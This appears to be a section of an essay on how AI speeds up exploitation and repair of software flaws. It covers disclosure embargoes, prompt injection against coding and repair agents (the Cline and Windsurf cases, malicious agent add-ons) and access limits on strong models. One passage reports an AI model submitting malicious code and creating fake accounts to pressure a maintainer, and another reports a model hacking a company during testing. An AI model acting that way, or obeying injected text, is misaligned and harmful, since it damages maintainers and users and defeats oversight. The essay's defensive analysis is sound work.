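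The requests alone are weak evidence, since automated scanners try common flaws on every web server they can find. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a working attack in under a minute from only a vague description of the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

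Attackers have started to automate turning patches into exploits. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described a system that compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw and tried to exploit it without human involvement. They found the system on an exposed server along with data from victims, as Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Two months earlier, the same researchers had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

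After two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software became public, security researchers used language models to write working attacks within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on models hit hundreds of organisations. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) suggests that organisations may now have only hours to install a fix. Microsoft released more than 600 fixes in a single month that year.

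The fastest cases may not be typical. Attackers were already using the PaperCut flaws before disclosure, so the software was an obvious target. Google's researchers also note that autonomous tools leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

### Embargoes and slow fixes

Duplicate discoveries have weakened the embargo, the period in which finders and maintainers keep a flaw private. Under the Linux kernel's documentation, people who find a bug with AI assistance should now treat it as public. The reason, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, is that several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time.

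Bachmeyer (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers should refuse an embargo and fix a flaw in the open if an attacker with a similar model may already have found it, because working in secret slows the fix. Someone posting for the company ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers, while private reports let maintainers work at their own pace.

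The longer a repair takes, the more likely it is that someone else finds the flaw during the embargo. Suppose the chance of this is 2% per day. Over a three-day embargo the chance is about 6%, and over two weeks about 25%. Over 58 days, the time from Wiz's report of two PHP flaws to the patched releases, it is about 69%. According to the timeline quoted in Willison (2026), PHP's developers took the first 28 of those days to acknowledge the report. The 2% is invented, and not every finder is an attacker, but an embargo that makes sense for a one-line fix may not make sense for a fix that takes weeks.

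Fixes that span several sites take longer to finish. Publishing them in pieces shows attackers what to look for in the files that still have the mistake, while holding everything back until the last site is ready lengthens the embargo. Making the patch large or untidy won't hide the flaw. PentesterLab (2026) points out that models can read diffs without fatigue and can increasingly pick out the few changes that matter.

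A series of Linux flaws in spring 2026 shows that patching one flaw can activate another. The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April, after its AI tool found it in about an hour of scanning. Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws of the same broad type, on 7 May (InfoQ, *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, 2026). The patch for one of the Dirty Frag flaws accidentally activated another flaw, Fragnesia, which William Bowling of Zellic found with an AI auditing tool, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*.

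The patch that came with the Fragnesia report closed one path and missed others. Kim explained this in an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) posted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, and advised keeping the affected kernel modules disabled for the time being. By 22 May, developers had merged the fifth version of a patch for the remaining public variants of Dirty Frag, along with a separate patch for Fragnesia, as Kim (2026) announced in *Linux kernel*. Several experts, working in public, had needed two weeks to cover the related paths.

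When a complete fix will take time, switching off the vulnerable feature is probably the best answer if users can do without it. Agents could also shorten the wait by drafting the edits for every site at once, and a second agent can try to bypass the patch before attackers do, as in P2Patch. Yomtov likewise advises developers to search their own fixes for gaps before shipping them. None of this shortens human review, though, and administrative steps are getting slower. The maintainer of the file-copying program rclone says GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so rclone publishes fixes without the number.

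### The repair agent as a target

A repair agent reads text written by strangers, including bug reports, code comments and commit messages, and it can edit files and run commands. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the text, a technique called prompt injection.

Published flaws in coding tools show that the risk is real. In March 2026, Willison (2026) described how crafted text given to the AI that sorted Cline's incoming issues was enough to compromise the coding agent's official releases. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, CVE-2026-30615 let planted text run commands, without a click, on the computer of a developer using the coding tool Windsurf. The Gemini CLI flaw in the FLAWED study was of the same kind.

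Attackers can also use add-ons to compromise agents. Researchers at Ox Security uploaded a harmless demonstration of a malicious add-on to 9 of the 11 main marketplaces for agent tools, and no marketplace caught it.

These cases concern coding agents in general, and in none of them did an attacker trick a repair agent into planting a new flaw. But an attacker might not need to plant one. In the FLAWED study, a plausible but wrong suggestion made clean patches much rarer. Someone who reports a real flaw with a misleading explanation could perhaps get a patch that blocks the PoC but leaves the flaw exploitable. This is a guess, because FLAWED tested mistaken advice, not malicious reports.

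Developers can limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without passwords or network access. Repair suits this arrangement better than most coding work, since an agent that already has the code and its dependencies rarely needs the internet. Developers should also keep the agent that reads strangers' reports separate from the system that publishes releases. The lack of this separation was the weak point in Cline's case. A sandbox can't contain a bad patch, because the patch is meant to leave it, so someone still has to read the patch.

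Agents can also cause harm when nobody has attacked them. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though the institute reports that no harm resulted. In August, Willison (2026) reported that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing. A maintainer who receives an unsolicited security patch therefore has reason to check what sent it as well as whether it works.

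### Who may use the strongest models

Much of the work of repairing a flaw is also needed to attack it. An agent finds the root cause, traces how an attacker's input reaches it and often, as in EviRepair, writes a script that triggers the flaw. A model that refuses all such requests is a poor repair tool, but accepting them all helps attackers.

The leading companies try to separate the two by looking at who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosen restrictions on security work for users the company has vetted. Mierczuk and colleagues had access through both programs for the FLAWED study, so other users might meet more refusals than they did.

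Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos, which it limited in April 2026 to selected partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to the news site daily.dev. The credits pay for running the model but not for volunteer maintainers' time.

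The main argument for limiting access to much stronger models is about timing. Schneier observes that finding and exploiting flaws seems to be easier than finding and fixing them. If so, releasing such a model to everyone at once would help attackers first, while early access would give defenders time to repair the most widely used software.

The argument against limits is that they often stop the wrong people. When Madhavapeddy tried to investigate a flaw in the OCaml project's own code, Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, did the work. The attackers' system that Google's researchers found was connected both to leading commercial models and to models running on the attackers' own machines. A refusal delays an honest maintainer or leaves them with a worse answer, but it barely hinders an attacker who has another model.

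This objection is strong for diagnosis that freely available models can already do. It is weaker for the best models, because attackers have no equal substitute until other models catch up. Limiting access to those models can still give defenders time, but the benefit depends on who gets access in the meantime. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* notes that organisations with early access could check their findings before reporting them, while for underfunded open-source projects the new models mostly meant a flood of reports.

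### Projects with and without maintainers

Automated repair tends to help well-maintained projects most. For example, according to tl;dr sec, Google's CodeMender sends patches to projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz without further setup, but only for memory errors in C and C++. To receive these patches, a project must already have fuzzing set up. Thorough tests also help, because an agent can run them on its own patch.

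The rclone project is struggling to handle security reports even though it has an active maintainer. It received about 20 in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. The maintainer uses AI to sort the reports and draft fixes, but says the reports still take up a huge amount of time.

Metabase (2026), itself an open-source company, argues that companies with private code have an easier time because they can scan their code and fix what they find on their own schedule, while anyone can scan an open project and demand a response. It expects both to end up in a similar position eventually, with open projects bearing more of the burden until then. Attackers can still study the finished program when its source code is private, but they have less to work with.

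Schneier, too, expects that automatically finding and fixing vulnerabilities will become a normal part of development and make software much more secure in the long run. He expects a more dangerous period first, partly because many systems can't be updated and many others never are.

Abandoned projects are in the worst position because a model can search their code for vulnerabilities as easily as any other code, but no maintainer is there to merge a fix. Distributors can patch their own copies, as Debian did with md4c, and a repair agent makes that less work. But Debian could copy a change from md4c's own developers. Without one, each distributor has to judge a model's patch to code it didn't write, probably without tests, and distributors may end up with different fixes for the same flaw.
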